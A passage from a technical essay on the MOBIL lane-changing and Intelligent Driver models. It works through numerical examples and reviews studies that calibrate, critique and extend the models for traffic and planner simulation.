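MOBIL needs another adjustment where overtaking on the right is banned. In the version in *Lateral driving behaviour*, a set of TU Delft lecture slides, the acceleration in the right-hand lane cannot exceed that in the left-hand lane, so a driver gains nothing by passing on the right.

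### A car behind a truck

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s, 40 metres behind a truck travelling at 22 m/s. In the next lane, the nearest car ahead is 150 metres away and travelling at 28 m/s, and the nearest car behind is 60 metres back and travelling at 30 m/s. No vehicle is following the car in its current lane. All drivers have the IDM parameter values from 2000.

Behind the truck, the driver's desired gap is 76 metres, including 34 metres because the car is closing in on the truck at 3 m/s. The desired gap is nearly twice the actual one, so the car has to brake. In the next lane, the leader is far away and pulling ahead, so the car could accelerate. The new follower is almost unobstructed now, but after the change it would be closing in on the car at 5 m/s.

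| | Before (m/s²) | After (m/s²) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car considering the change | −2.13 | +0.50 | +2.63 |
| New follower | +0.16 | −2.57 | −2.73 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the incentive criterion is 2.63 − 2.73p > 0.2, which holds for any p below about 0.9. Every driver in the usual range of politeness therefore changes lanes, but a driver with p = 1 stays behind the truck.

The safety criterion allows the change if b_safe is 4 m/s², since the new follower would brake at about 2.6 m/s². With the textbook's limit of 2 m/s², it forbids the change regardless of politeness. If the follower were only 40 metres back, it would have to brake at 6.1 m/s², which exceeds both limits.

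Solving the safety criterion for the gap gives the shortest distance at which the new follower may be:

s_min = s\* / √((a_free + b_safe) / a)

Here s\* is the new follower's desired gap, and a_free is the acceleration it would have on an empty road. With a limit of 4 m/s², the follower in the example must be at least 49 metres back, and with a limit of 2 m/s², at least 67. If it were also driving at 25 m/s, 17 metres would be enough at the higher limit, a time gap of about 0.7 seconds and less than half the driver's desired 1.6 seconds. MOBIL is therefore a gap-acceptance rule in which the critical gap depends on the speeds.

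### What MOBIL takes over from the car-following model

Georgantas lists the advantages of this construction. It needs few new parameters, and it cannot contradict the car-following model because it uses the same accelerations. If the car-following model is collision-free, the combination is too. Any refinement of the car-following model, such as looking further ahead, automatically applies to lane changes as well.

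A crude car-following model gives crude lane changes. When Treiber and Kesting insert the optimal velocity model, in which drivers ignore speed differences, MOBIL essentially becomes a comparison of gaps. The driver changes lanes if something is in the way, the gap ahead in the next lane is longer, and the gap behind exceeds a safe distance set by the follower's speed, even if the follower is approaching fast. According to *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* (2009), several earlier lane-changing models are special cases of this kind, with politeness left out.

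MOBIL also inherits the IDM's hard braking after a cut-in, which Treiber and Kesting call an overreaction in their 2010 description of their simulator. The follower 40 metres back could avoid a collision by braking constantly at about 0.3 m/s² if the car in front held its speed, but the IDM brakes at 6.1 m/s². According to the textbook, drivers in recorded traffic accept a short gap for a while after a lane change and brake as little as possible while it grows. The safety criterion can forbid a lane change because of the exaggerated braking, and the incentive criterion counts that braking as a disadvantage to the other driver. Simulated drivers are therefore probably too reluctant to pull out in front of faster traffic.

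Aggressive IDM settings don't always make lane-changing more aggressive, although Treiber and Kesting also count this link, which needs no further parameter, as an advantage. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2008) gives IDM values for several types of driver. With these values, when a driver is stuck behind the truck at a steady 22 m/s and the next lane is empty, the aggressive driver would gain 1.8 m/s² by moving over and the timid one 0.6. But in the worked example, where the car is still closing in on the truck, the timid driver gains 4.7 m/s² and the aggressive one 2.1. The timid driver wants a longer gap and a gentler approach, so at 40 metres the model already has him braking hard, and he gains more by changing lanes. A tester who wants a driver that changes lanes often therefore can't assume that the aggressive settings will produce one.

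The IDM can also give the wrong acceleration when two cars are side by side. The gap is then negative, and Treiber and Kesting say that the car-following model must return a prohibitively strong deceleration. The IDM squares the ratio of the desired gap to the actual one, so the minus sign disappears. The result is still strong braking at motorway speeds. But if two five-metre cars move exactly side by side at 1 m/s, the equation gives the second car a mild acceleration of about 0.35 m/s², and the safety criterion would let the first car move into the space the second one occupies. The programmer therefore has to exclude negative gaps separately.

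### What politeness can and cannot do

According to *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL*, politeness is meant to prevent a driver from changing lanes for a small advantage if that would obstruct someone else, and to let a "pushy" driver make a slower driver ahead move aside.

The worked example shows the obstructing case. In the pushy case, a car is cruising in the left lane at its desired speed of 25 m/s, with both lanes clear ahead and nobody nearby in the right lane, so its driver gains nothing by moving over. Another car is following at the same speed and would like to go faster. Its present acceleration is zero, so a clear road would let it gain its full free acceleration. For a follower with the parameter values of 2000, that is 0.5 m/s², and the driver ahead moves aside if p is above 0.4. For the aggressive driver of Kesting and colleagues, it is 1.7 m/s², and a p of just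 over 0.12 is enough. The distance between the cars makes no difference as long as the follower is following steadily, because the pressure in the model comes from how much faster the follower could be going.

Georgantas describes drivers with p above 1 as altruists who would accept a disadvantage if it helped the followers enough, but the inequality allows this at any positive p. The polite driver may even have to brake hard, because the safety criterion limits only the new follower's braking. Treiber and Kesting see no need for a separate check on the driver changing lanes, since nobody would want to move to a lane where they had to brake harder, but this is true only when p = 0. Suppose a car at 30 m/s is 40 metres behind one at 25 m/s. Under the IDM, the faster car brakes at 6.1 m/s². With the road clear it would accelerate slightly, a gain of 6.3 m/s². With p = 0.5 this gain counts as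 3.2, so the slower driver would change lanes even if it meant braking almost 3 m/s² harder than before. A simulator that uses politeness should apply the safety limit to both cars.

The more important restriction is that p affects only the driver's decisions about their own lane changes, not how they accelerate or brake. In the merge from the slip road, the obvious polite response for car B is to slow down and open a gap. But the IDM alone controls B's speed and does not include p, so B closes the gap to car A in the same way whether p is 0 or 1.

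B could also make room by moving to the next lane, as many drivers do at an on-ramp, but MOBIL gives B no reason to do this either. The incentive criterion includes only the accelerations of B, the car behind B and the car that would be behind B in the next lane. The ego vehicle, still on the slip road, is none of these, so its potential gain doesn't affect B's decision. *Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations* (2024) presents a separate model for this response and places MOBIL among the simplistic rule-based approaches.

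So p describes something narrower than courtesy. The TU Delft slides distinguish mandatory, desired and courtesy lane changes, and MOBIL produces a courtesy change only for a car directly behind. The textbook gives the example of a driver who deliberately blocks speeding cars "to teach them the traffic rules". A constant p can't represent this driver, because he is polite to everyone who keeps to the speed limit. A negative p makes the driver count other people's losses as gains, and earlier studies interpreted it as malice. Taguiam, Pacson and Palmiano (2019) tried to measure p for Philippine drivers in *Exploratory Study in Calibrating the Politeness Factor of MOBIL* and concluded that a negative value does not always indicate malice.

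### A decision from a single instant

Kesting and colleagues divide lane-changing into three levels. At the strategic level, drivers choose a lane because of their route. At the tactical level, they prepare for the change by speeding up or slowing down, and drivers in the other lane may cooperate. At the operational level, they decide whether to change right now. MOBIL covers only the operational level. Treiber and Kesting left out the other two to keep the model as simple as possible, and most of its assumptions follow from this choice.

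A MOBIL driver considers only current positions and speeds, and only the adjacent lane. In *Tactical Lane Change Model with Sequential Maneuver Planning*, published the same year as MOBIL, Webster, Suzuki and Kuwahara criticised existing models for judging only the next lane change. On a three-lane road, a driver may have to cross a slow middle lane to reach a fast one. MOBIL requires each lane change to be beneficial by itself, so the driver never makes the first one. Webster and colleagues instead had each simulated driver build a tree of possible manoeuvres at every time step and choose among whole sequences.

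Judging lanes by the present moment also misleads drivers in a jam. Suppose traffic in both lanes alternates between 10 and 40 km/h over stretches of equal length, with each slow stretch beside a fast one, and this pattern drifts backwards at 15 km/h. Relative to the pattern, a car moves at 25 km/h in slow stretches and 55 km/h in fast ones, so it spends about 69% of its time in slow stretches, beside faster traffic. The same is true in the other lane, although both lanes take equally long. Treiber and Kesting note that this illusion makes their simulated drivers change lanes more often than they need to. It misleads real drivers too, but they can learn from experience, whereas a MOBIL driver, like an IDM driver, has no memory.

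In *Analysis of two rule-based lane change models utilising naturalistic vehicle trajectory data*, Hofbaur, Calvert and colleagues (2026) fitted MOBIL to the recorded paths of real vehicles and found that it does not reproduce drivers' anticipation well. It treats a car close ahead in the target lane as an obstacle even if that car is moving faster, while real drivers often do not, presumably because they know that the gap will soon grow.

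This seems to contradict Treiber and Kesting, who warn that IDM drivers accept very small gaps behind faster cars. Both can be right, because the IDM's response depends on how much faster the other car is. When a driver at 25 m/s has a new leader 15 metres ahead, the IDM with the parameter values from 2000 brakes at 2.5 m/s² if the leader is 1 m/s faster, and accelerates slightly if it is 3 m/s faster. Treiber and Kesting suggest a lower limit on the desired gap to prevent such "close shaves", which they think most drivers would find uncomfortable. With that limit, the driver would brake at about 1.1 m/s² even behind a leader that is 3 m/s faster. If Hofbaur and colleagues are right about real drivers, the limit makes the simulated lane changes less realistic.

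MOBIL does not model sideways movement, so a car is in one lane at one time step and in the next lane at the following one. Real lane changes take a few seconds, and many simulators draw a smooth path on the screen, but Treiber and Kesting explain that for the other simulated drivers the car is already in the new lane when the drawn movement begins. The simulated driver also does not use an indicator. A human driver, or a planner, can often tell that a car is about to pull out because it signals or drifts towards the line. If the simulator gives the planner only the jump, a planner that reads such signs well scores no better than one that ignores them. If the programmer adds a smooth path, the planner can observe the movement, but the other traffic will react to the lane change before it is visible.

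MOBIL also assumes that a lane change affects only two followers and that the driver can predict how they will react. The simulator calculates each follower's reaction with that follower's own parameters. Treiber and Kesting concede that drivers cannot read minds, but argue that they can at least tell a truck from a car and a sluggish driver from an agile one. The prediction also assumes that the follower will stay in its lane and brake. Khan and colleagues describe an experiment by the German Aerospace Center in which twenty people drove in linked simulators. One driver was stuck behind a braking car in the right lane while a faster car approached in the middle lane. If the left lane was free, most of the stuck drivers pulled out in front of the faster car, and most drivers of the faster car moved left for them. If the left lane was occupied, most of the stuck drivers waited until the faster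 car had passed. MOBIL treats the two cases identically, because neither of its criteria includes whether the follower can move to another lane.

In a planner test, the new follower may be the ego vehicle. The simulator still predicts its braking with the car-following model, using parameters the programmer has assigned, but the planner may brake later, brake more gently or change lanes. MOBIL's guarantee of accident-free traffic therefore does not cover the ego vehicle. This would hardly matter in the worked example, where a follower 60 metres back and 5 m/s faster has 12 seconds before it reaches the car in front. In dense traffic, where much shorter gaps pass the safety check, a wrong prediction could lead to a crash, and the tester would have to find out whether the simulated driver's prediction or the planner's response was unreasonable.

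### Lane changes that a driver has to make

Everything so far concerns discretionary changes, which a driver makes to get ahead. A driver whose lane ends, or who needs an exit, has to change lanes even at a disadvantage. For these mandatory changes, Treiber and Kesting set both the politeness factor and the threshold to zero. When a car joins a main road from a side road, they treat the incentive as always present and check only safety. They then apply the safety limit to the joining car as well as to the new follower, because the incentive criterion no longer keeps the joining car out of a gap that is too short.

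MOBIL's rule works when there is plenty of room, but it works badly when the driver has to create the opportunity, because it can only wait for a gap. If a simulated car on a slip road is travelling at the same 25 m/s as the traffic beside it, it can merge 17 metres ahead of the next car, with that car's braking limited to 4 m/s². If it has to stop at the end of the slip road, the next car must be 131 metres away. A human driver would adjust speed early to line up with a gap, and somebody on the motorway might make one. MOBIL includes neither of these tactical measures. Treiber and Kesting accordingly say that their approach reaches its limits when cars merge into a congested lane or when cars from two lanes take turns in a zipper pattern.

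MOBIL also does not account for a driver's route. A simulated car that is due to turn left at the next junction will stay on the right if traffic moves faster there. Backfrieder and colleagues developed an extension, which they tested on MOBIL, to get vehicles into the correct lane before an intersection. Programmers who use MOBIL on anything more complicated than a stretch of open motorway need to add rules of this kind, and lane changes then depend on those rules as well as on p, b_safe and the threshold.

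## 2008 to 2019: fitting the parameters to real drivers, and how far they can be read

An engineer can read these added rules in the program code, just as they can read p or T. Researchers have fitted the IDM to recorded traffic to investigate whether the numbers also describe real drivers.

### What readable parameters give an engineer

Zhou and colleagues, following Treiber and Kesting, link each IDM parameter to a driving situation, such as T to steady following and s₀ to creeping traffic. Kesting and colleagues add that the parameters can be measured and have realistic values. For example, cars queuing at a traffic light typically stand 1 to 5 metres apart, and drivers in dense traffic typically keep a time gap of about 1.4 seconds, although German road authorities recommend 1.8.

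Even a count of passing cars gives an estimate of T. In dense traffic, the model implies

Q ≈ (1 − ρ(l + s₀)) / T

where Q is the number of cars passing per second, ρ the number of cars per metre of lane and l the length of a car. Suppose a lane holds 50 cars per kilometre, and each takes up 7 metres including its standstill gap. The cars then occupy 35% of the lane. If 1,560 of them pass per hour, or one every 2.3 seconds, T is 0.65 × 2.3, or 1.5 seconds.

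An engineer can also specify a type of driver in five numbers, with the exponent δ fixed at 4. Kesting and colleagues suggest these:

| | Normal | Timid | Aggressive | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed v₀ (km/h) | 120 | 100 | 140 | 85 |
| Desired time gap T (s) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Standstill gap s₀ (m) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Maximum acceleration a (m/s²) | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
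| Comfortable deceleration b (m/s²) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

They argue for these values from typical traffic and common sense, and do not measure drivers known to be timid or aggressive.

When a simulated car behaves oddly, the engineer can trace the behaviour to one part of the equation. In the merge, suppose B is travelling at 25 m/s with the parameter values from 2000, and the ego vehicle enters its lane 20 metres ahead at 23 m/s. B brakes at 7.1 m/s². Its desired gap is about 65 metres, including 23 metres from the closing-in term. Without that term, B would brake at 2.7 m/s², so the 2 m/s speed difference causes more than half of the braking. The engineer can confirm this by rerunning the merge with the ego vehicle at 25 m/s.

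The model has no randomness, so nothing else changes between the two runs. A tester can usually make learned traffic repeatable too, by fixing its random seed, but still could not divide the learned driver's braking into a part due to the gap and a part due to the speed difference.

### Fitting the model to a recorded drive

To fit, or calibrate, the IDM, a researcher needs a recording of one car following another. The simulated follower starts at the real follower's position and speed, the leader moves along its recorded path, and the IDM computes how the follower moves. The researcher measures how much the simulated gap differs from the recorded one, then changes the parameters and repeats the run until the error stops falling.

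In *How do human factors affect the explanatory power of driver models?*, Punzo, Iannelli and colleagues (2026) fitted 800 versions of the IDM and its relatives to 109 recordings from the United States, Germany and Japan, for a total of 87,200 fits. They measured error as the sum of the errors in gap and speed. To search for the best parameters, they used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate parameter sets, here 1,000, and recombines the best ones. When they repeated the search for the version with the most parameters, it reached the same solution 95% of the time. The search therefore seems reliable, and any doubt about the fitted values has to come from the data or the equation.

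Measurement error makes it hard to compare accelerations directly, even though acceleration is what the IDM calculates. The widely used NGSIM recordings come from cameras above two Californian freeways, which captured each car's position ten times a second. Abassi, Bouazzouni and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, put the error in these positions at about 10 centimetres. Calculating an acceleration takes three successive positions, and if the middle one is 10 centimetres off, the result is wrong by 2 × 0.1 / 0.1², or 20 m/s². The same error changes a 20-metre gap by only half a percent. Smoothing the data removes most of the spikes in acceleration, but it also flattens real braking.

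A second advantage of gaps is that small errors in acceleration accumulate in them, so the error is visible if the simulated driver consistently brakes a little too late. But a fairly good fit to gaps is easy to achieve, because any simulated car that stays behind its leader has to match the leader's speed in the long run.

Abassi and colleagues fitted the IDM to smoothed accelerations, with one set of parameters for all drivers. Three of the five parameters ended up at the limits they had set: a desired speed of 40 m/s (144 km/h), a standstill gap of half a metre and a comfortable deceleration of 6 m/s², which is close to emergency braking. These values are implausible as a description of the typical driver in a Californian traffic jam. Abassi and colleagues conclude that the IDM equation has the wrong form for momentary accelerations.

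A simpler explanation for the desired speed, v₀, is that these recordings contain almost no information about it. Their median speed was 7.7 m/s, and at that speed, raising v₀ from 25 to 40 m/s changes the IDM's acceleration by less than 1% of the maximum acceleration, a.

The fit also looks suspiciously bad. Abassi and colleagues report an R² of −68%, where 100% is a perfect prediction and 0% is no better than always predicting the average acceleration. Parameter values within their limits that describe a driver who hardly accelerates or brakes would probably have scored close to zero. Their search method improves the parameters step by step from a starting point, so it may have stopped far from the best values. The result is therefore weak evidence against the equation, but it shows how strange the values can be when a fit goes wrong.

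### What the fitted values reveal about a driver

The fitted parameters can be wrong even when the simulated gap closely matches the recorded one. With the values from 2000, including a time gap of 1.6 seconds and a desired speed of 120 km/h, a driver at a steady 25 m/s keeps a gap of about 51 metres. A driver with a time gap of 1.8 seconds and a desired speed of 144 km/h keeps almost exactly the same gap. If the recording shows only steady following at that speed, no fitting method can distinguish the two drivers. At 15 m/s, their gaps would differ by nearly 3 metres.

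Sharma, Zheng and Bhaskar (2019), in *Is more always better?*, studied this problem mainly with artificial recordings, so that they could choose which driving situations each one contained. They fitted the IDM and Newell's model, which has fewer parameters. In the IDM, more than one parameter determined the acceleration in each situation, so they found no one-to-one match between parameters and situations. In Newell's model, they found such a match between cruising and the desired speed. Zhou and colleagues' list is still a useful guide to where each parameter matters most, but a researcher cannot measure one parameter in one situation and ignore the others.

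Sharma and colleagues also found that recordings with more kinds of driving did not give smaller fitting errors, but the average parameter values from these recordings predicted other drives more accurately. A small fitting error is therefore weak evidence that the parameters are right. *A Novel Feature-Sharing Auto-Regressive Neural Network for Enhanced Car-Following Model Calibration* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) likewise reports that existing methods often produce inaccurate parameters when some driving situations are missing.

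Complete recordings are rare. Punzo, Iannelli and colleagues selected their recordings by the completeness rule of Sharma and colleagues, and excluded lane changes and anything shorter than 30 seconds. The remaining German recordings averaged 40 seconds and the American ones 50, which was too short to fit the model on one half of a drive and test it on the other.

Some parameters hardly affect the fit. Punzo, Montanino and Ciuffo (2015), in *Do We Really Need to Calibrate All the Parameters?*, varied the IDM parameters and the recorded leader, and calculated how much each contributed to the variation in the model's error. They used all the trajectories in a cleaned-up version of one NGSIM dataset. The choice of leader affected the error considerably more than any choice of parameters. They then fixed three of the six parameters and fitted the other three, which gave about the same accuracy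 as fitting all six and made the search much faster.

If fixing three of the parameters does not noticeably worsen the fit, reproducing traffic takes less calibration. But it also means the recordings contain little information about those three, although a full fit will still produce a value for each. This makes it harder to treat the fitted values as facts about a driver.

Researchers also have to choose the right three parameters to fix. Punzo and Ciuffo (2011), in *Sensitivity analysis of microscopic traffic flow models*, found that much of the uncertainty in the IDM's output comes from some of the parameters that researchers usually fix. Ciuffo, Punzo and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the robustness of sensitivity analysis results*, complained that modellers had no established procedure for choosing which parameters to fit and relied on personal experience. They also warned that the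 fitted values could be unrealistic.

The equation itself also limits the accuracy. When Punzo, Iannelli and colleagues compared the basic IDM with four closely related models, it gave the best fit for only 10 of the 109 recordings and the worst for 44. However, its error depended less on the leader's behaviour than the other models' errors did, so its accuracy was more consistent.

Parameters that fit ordinary driving may also be useless for emergencies. The recordings contain practically no collisions, so they provide little information about how drivers behave just before one. The basic IDM does not crash, so Punzo, Iannelli and colleagues added human limitations such as delayed or mistaken perception to the models. Most of the fitted versions that could crash had at least 100,000 rear-end collisions per 100 million kilometres, about 10,000 times the rate on Italian motorways. They also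 found that the parameters with the most influence on accuracy in ordinary driving were those most closely associated with crashes, so changing them to improve that accuracy can make the crash rate worse, and vice versa.

*Calibrating microscopic traffic models with macroscopic data* (2024) points out that parameters fitted to individual drivers may produce inaccurate traffic patterns. In the German jams, by contrast, the traffic was realistic but the individual drivers were not necessarily realistic.

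### Why the simulated car braked and why a person would

In the merge, B braked at 7.1 m/s² because it was 20 metres behind a slower car and its desired gap was 65 metres. The engineer knows this explanation is complete, because nothing else entered the calculation. A human driver in B's place might have braked because she saw brake lights further ahead, or because she had been looking at her phone and was startled. Another might have noticed that the merging car was accelerating and not braked at all.

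Fitted values raise the same difficulty, because a time gap of 2.5 seconds might belong to a timid driver, a tired one or one who has just left a traffic jam. Kesting and colleagues describe drivers keeping longer time gaps after a while in congestion. They model this by letting the time gap T rise to as much as 1.8 times its normal value, with an adjustment time of about five minutes. A driver whose T is normally 1.5 seconds would have a T of 2.7 seconds after a long standstill. A 40-second recording covers only a small part of this process, so the fitted T may reflect recent congestion rather than the driver's usual behaviour.

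Knowing why the simulated car braked is enough for finding errors in a simulation. A developer who wants to claim that a planner can cope with human drivers also needs evidence, which readable parameters do not provide, that people brake in similar circumstances and about as hard.

### NOVA: searching the data for an equation

Treiber and colleagues chose the form of the IDM and left only the parameters to be fitted. NOVA, by contrast, searches for the form as well. Abassi and colleagues gave the program 4.8 million observations of 3,060 drivers from the NGSIM recordings. It combined quantities such as gap and speed into more than 10,000 candidate expressions and looked for those that best predicted the driver's acceleration 0.8 seconds later. The best short equation was

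acceleration = −0.468 + 1.266 · tanh(u) + 0.194 · h

Here u is the leader's speed minus the follower's, in m/s, and h is the current time gap in seconds. The function tanh is nearly proportional to u for small speed differences and levels off at 1 and −1 for large ones. The equation has an R² of 29%, compared with −68% for the IDM.

A reader can work out this driver's behaviour from the equation. At equal speeds, the acceleration is zero when the time gap is 0.468/0.194, or 2.4 seconds. The driver cannot brake harder than 0.468 + 1.266, or about 1.7 m/s², however fast the gap is closing. A car approaching a stationary queue at 20 m/s would run into it. The equation predicts ordinary motorway driving better than the fitted IDM, but it cannot replace the IDM as a simulated driver.

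A longer version uses the speed range, the driver's aggressiveness and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. It predicts accelerations slightly better, but in 30-second simulations behind recorded leaders it crashed in 44.5% of runs, compared with 3.5% for the short equation and 0.01% for the IDM. Abassi and colleagues attribute the crashes to the 0.8-second shift, because the equation describes what a driver will do shortly, not what is needed now to avoid a crash. But they fitted the short equation to the same shifted data, and it rarely crashed.

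The printed formula suggests a better explanation. Its last term, 3.197 − 3.223 · tanh(time to collision), is close to zero when a collision is several seconds away, but it adds 0.7 m/s² of acceleration at one second and approaches 3.2 m/s² as the time runs out. The simulated driver therefore brakes less, or even speeds up, just before hitting the car in front. When Abassi and colleagues added a rule that forces braking of at least 2 m/s² when the time to collision is below 1.5 seconds, the crash rate fell to 2.5%. A reader can find the fault in this formula with simple arithmetic, which would hardly be possible with a neural network.

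With the extra braking rule, the longer version also predicted speeds better than the IDM. After 30 seconds, its typical error was 5.3 m/s, compared with 9.2 m/s for the IDM. The IDM in this comparison used the implausible parameters from the acceleration fit, so it may well do better when fitted to gaps.

Abassi and colleagues used the same approach for lane changes. The resulting model predicted whether 502 drivers not used to fit it would move left, move right or stay. Averaged over the three choices, it was right 67.4% of the time, compared with 37.6% for MOBIL and 33.3% for guessing. The new model uses 16 quantities, including the lane number, which is not an input to MOBIL, but it still correctly predicted fewer than half of the moves to the right. MOBIL's score also depends on the car-following model used to calculate its accelerations, and the IDM as fitted here would give poor ones.

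### Neuro-Symbolic Drive: calculations as training text

In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) take advantage of how readable the IDM and MOBIL are to train a neural network. The network takes camera images and produces a written explanation, then a path for the car. Developers usually train such networks on explanations that people or other models wrote afterwards, which may have little to do with what determined the path. Gao and colleagues instead ran three rule-based planners in simulation and turned their intermediate calculations into text. One planner used the IDM, another used the IDM with MOBIL, and the third, PDM-Closed, generated several possible paths and scored them.

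In one example, a car travelling at 4.3 m/s is 11.6 metres from a red light. The text reads "Gap tight (11.6m vs 12.9m needed)" and gives a deceleration of 0.28 m/s². In the IDM, the gap term is (12.9/11.6)², or 1.24, and the speed term is 0.03 if the desired speed is 10 m/s. Subtracting both from 1 leaves −0.27. With a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s², that is a deceleration of 0.27 m/s², close to the figure in the text.

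A more detailed version of the same text takes the 12.9 metres straight from the calculation but wrongly calls it the "safe stopping distance". It is the IDM's desired gap. At 4.3 m/s, a car braking at a comfortable 1.67 m/s² stops in less than 6 metres.

Training with explanations helped the network learn. With three cameras, its path over the next three seconds differed from the planner's by an average of 0.47 metres without explanations, 0.28 metres with short ones and 0.26 metres with detailed ones. These figures measure how well the network imitates a rule-based planner, not how well it drives, and Gao and colleagues did not let it control a car in closed-loop simulation. The planner's calculation determines its path. The network has learned to produce similar text and then a similar path, but the smaller error does not prove that its path depends on the text in the same way. Gao and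 colleagues caution that readable reasoning does not guarantee correct behaviour.

The choice of planner mattered more than the explanations. A network trained only on the IDM-MOBIL planner was off by 3.6 metres on average, compared with about 0.4 metres for a network trained on either of the other two planners alone. Gao and colleagues attribute the larger error to the IDM-MOBIL planner's limited ability to handle turns, intersections and many traffic controls. Its calculations were just as easy to read as those of the other planners.

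## 2010 to 2021: what the car-following equation leaves out

An IDM driver watches only the car directly ahead, reacts without delay, judges every distance exactly and responds to the same situation in the same way each time. Researchers, including the model's creators, have compared these assumptions with real driving and proposed changes. Most keep the original equation and add to it.

### Braking for a cut-in

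Suppose car B is travelling at 25 m/s when another vehicle moves into its lane 15 metres ahead, also at 25 m/s. With the parameter values from 2000, B's desired gap is 2 + 25 × 1.6, or 42 metres. The gap term is therefore (42/15)², or 7.84, and the speed term is 0.32. B's acceleration is 0.73 × (1 − 0.32 − 7.84), or −5.2 m/s². That is about three times the comfortable deceleration, although the cars would never touch if both held their speed.

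Lowering b, the comfortable deceleration, does not make this driver gentler, because b appears only in the closing-speed term of the desired gap, and that term is zero when the two vehicles travel at the same speed.

Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009), in *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*, attribute the overreaction to the model's cautious braking term, which prevents a crash even if the leader suddenly brakes to a standstill as hard as it can. Human drivers trust the leader not to do this without a reason, and they are usually right. Many drive without accidents at time gaps well below one second, shorter than an attentive driver's reaction time.

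After a lane change, real drivers accept an abnormally short gap and widen it gradually. *A formulation of the relaxation phenomenon* deals with this behaviour.

Kesting and colleagues wanted to use the IDM for adaptive cruise control in real cars, where such braking would be unacceptable. Their version calculates a second, more optimistic acceleration, which assumes that the leader will keep its present acceleration for the next few seconds. It is the highest acceleration with which B would still avoid a collision. When B is closing in on a leader that will still be moving at the closest point, the formula is

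a_CAH = a_l − Δv² / (2s)

where a_l is the leader's acceleration and CAH stands for "constant-acceleration heuristic". In the example, both terms are zero, so B would not need to brake at all. This formula cannot control a car by itself, because B would then stay 15 metres behind its leader indefinitely. Kesting and colleagues use it to judge whether the IDM is overreacting. If the IDM brakes no harder than the optimistic formula, its acceleration applies unchanged. Otherwise, the model combines the two:

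a_ACC = (1 − c) · a_IDM + c · [a_CAH + b · tanh((a_IDM − a_CAH) / b)]

Since tanh never goes below −1, the term in square brackets is at most b below the optimistic acceleration, however hard the IDM would brake. The new parameter c is the "coolness factor". Setting c = 0 gives the original IDM, and Kesting and colleagues use c = 0.99. In the example, B's acceleration is then 0.01 × (−5.2) + 0.99 × (−1.66), so B brakes at 1.7 m/s² instead of 5.2.

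In their own test, a vehicle cut in 10 metres ahead of a car when both were travelling at 80 km/h. The IDM braked at up to 8 m/s², the limit they had set for physically possible braking, while the new version stayed within its comfortable deceleration of 2 m/s². The new version also lost slightly less speed, slowing to 69 km/h compared with 68 for the IDM. When the following car was travelling at 110 km/h instead, both versions initially had to brake near the limit. The new version eased off sooner and came within 4 metres of the other vehicle, compared with 5.5 for the IDM.

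The cruise-control version also responds to the leader's acceleration, which the IDM ignores. If the vehicle that cut in front of B began braking at 8 m/s², B's braking would jump from 1.7 to 5.2 m/s² in the same time step. The gentler driver can therefore remain essentially crash-free, but only if it detects the leader's braking instantly.

MOBIL benefits too, because it uses the car-following model's accelerations. In the earlier lane-change example, the IDM made a follower 40 metres back brake at 6.1 m/s², which exceeds a safety limit of 4 m/s². The cruise-control version gives about 2.0 m/s², so the lane change meets the limit. *Extending the Intelligent Driver Model in SUMO*, by Salles, Kaufmann and Reuss, reports the same problem in SUMO, a widely used open-source traffic simulator. Without this modification, its IDM vehicles often either stay in their lane or change lanes and then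 brake hard.

The choice of version can also affect a planner's score if the test penalizes the ego vehicle for making others brake hard. The same cut-in causes braking of 5.2 m/s² with one version and 1.7 m/s² with the other.

### Reaction time and looking ahead

Treiber, Kesting and Helbing had addressed reaction time in 2006, in *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models*. In dense traffic on German freeways, the most common time gap is 0.9 to 1 second, about as long as a typical reaction time, and some drivers follow at only 0.3 seconds. Nobody can do that safely by watching only the car directly ahead, so Treiber and his colleagues concluded that drivers must also watch the cars beyond it.

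Their Human Driver Model adds four features to the IDM or a similar model:

- The driver responds to the gap, speed and speed difference of T′ seconds ago. This reaction time is a matter of physiology, whereas the desired time gap T describes a driving style.
- The driver misjudges the gap, typically by 5%, and the speed difference. These errors last for about 20 seconds, since someone who underestimates a distance now will probably still underestimate it a moment later.
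- The driver knows about the delay and corrects for it, for instance by subtracting the distance by which the gap should have shrunk in the meantime.
- The driver responds to several vehicles ahead, and the model adds up the braking that each of them causes.

The gap term falls with the square of the distance, so in steady traffic the second car ahead, at twice the distance, has a quarter of the first car's effect, and the third has a ninth. Reacting to five cars instead of one would lengthen the following distance by 21%. Treiber and colleagues cancel this by dividing T and s₀ by 1.21, so a driver meant to behave as if T were 1.5 seconds is given a T of 1.24 seconds.

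They tested the model on a line of 100 cars behind a leader that slowed from 15.3 to 14.0 m/s. The disturbance died out for reaction times up to 0.8 seconds when each driver watched only one car, and up to 1.3 seconds when each watched five. At longer reaction times the disturbance grew, but cars crashed only above 1.8 seconds, which was longer than the 1.68 seconds between them.

Watching several cars ahead helps because a driver who watches only the next car must wait for each driver in between to react. If every driver has a reaction time of one second, that driver cannot respond to braking by the fifth car ahead for at least five seconds, while a driver who watches all five starts to respond after one second. This early response is weak, because the fifth car accounts for less than 3% of the braking term in steady traffic, but it gives the driver more time.

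With suitable values, the effects of reaction time and looking ahead largely cancel out, and the simulated jams resemble those of the original IDM. Treiber and colleagues suggest that this is why such simple models work so well. The extended model also produces longer intervals between stop-and-go waves, which matches German freeway data better. In the A5 simulation, the IDM's waves had come too often.

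The two omissions do not cancel out when a vehicle cuts in ahead of B. With a reaction time of one second, B's equation would still use the gap from before the cut-in, so B would travel 25 metres before responding. Watching the cars further ahead would not warn B of a vehicle coming from the side. Leaving out reaction time is therefore a much more serious fault in a planner test than in a study of traffic jams.

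A tester could give a simulated driver a long reaction time to represent someone who looks up too late, which the collision-free IDM cannot do. This would be useful for finding out how a planner copes with such a driver, but not for estimating how often the planner would crash. In the work of Punzo and colleagues, most of the fitted models that could crash did so much too often.

### Randomness and the 25-car experiment

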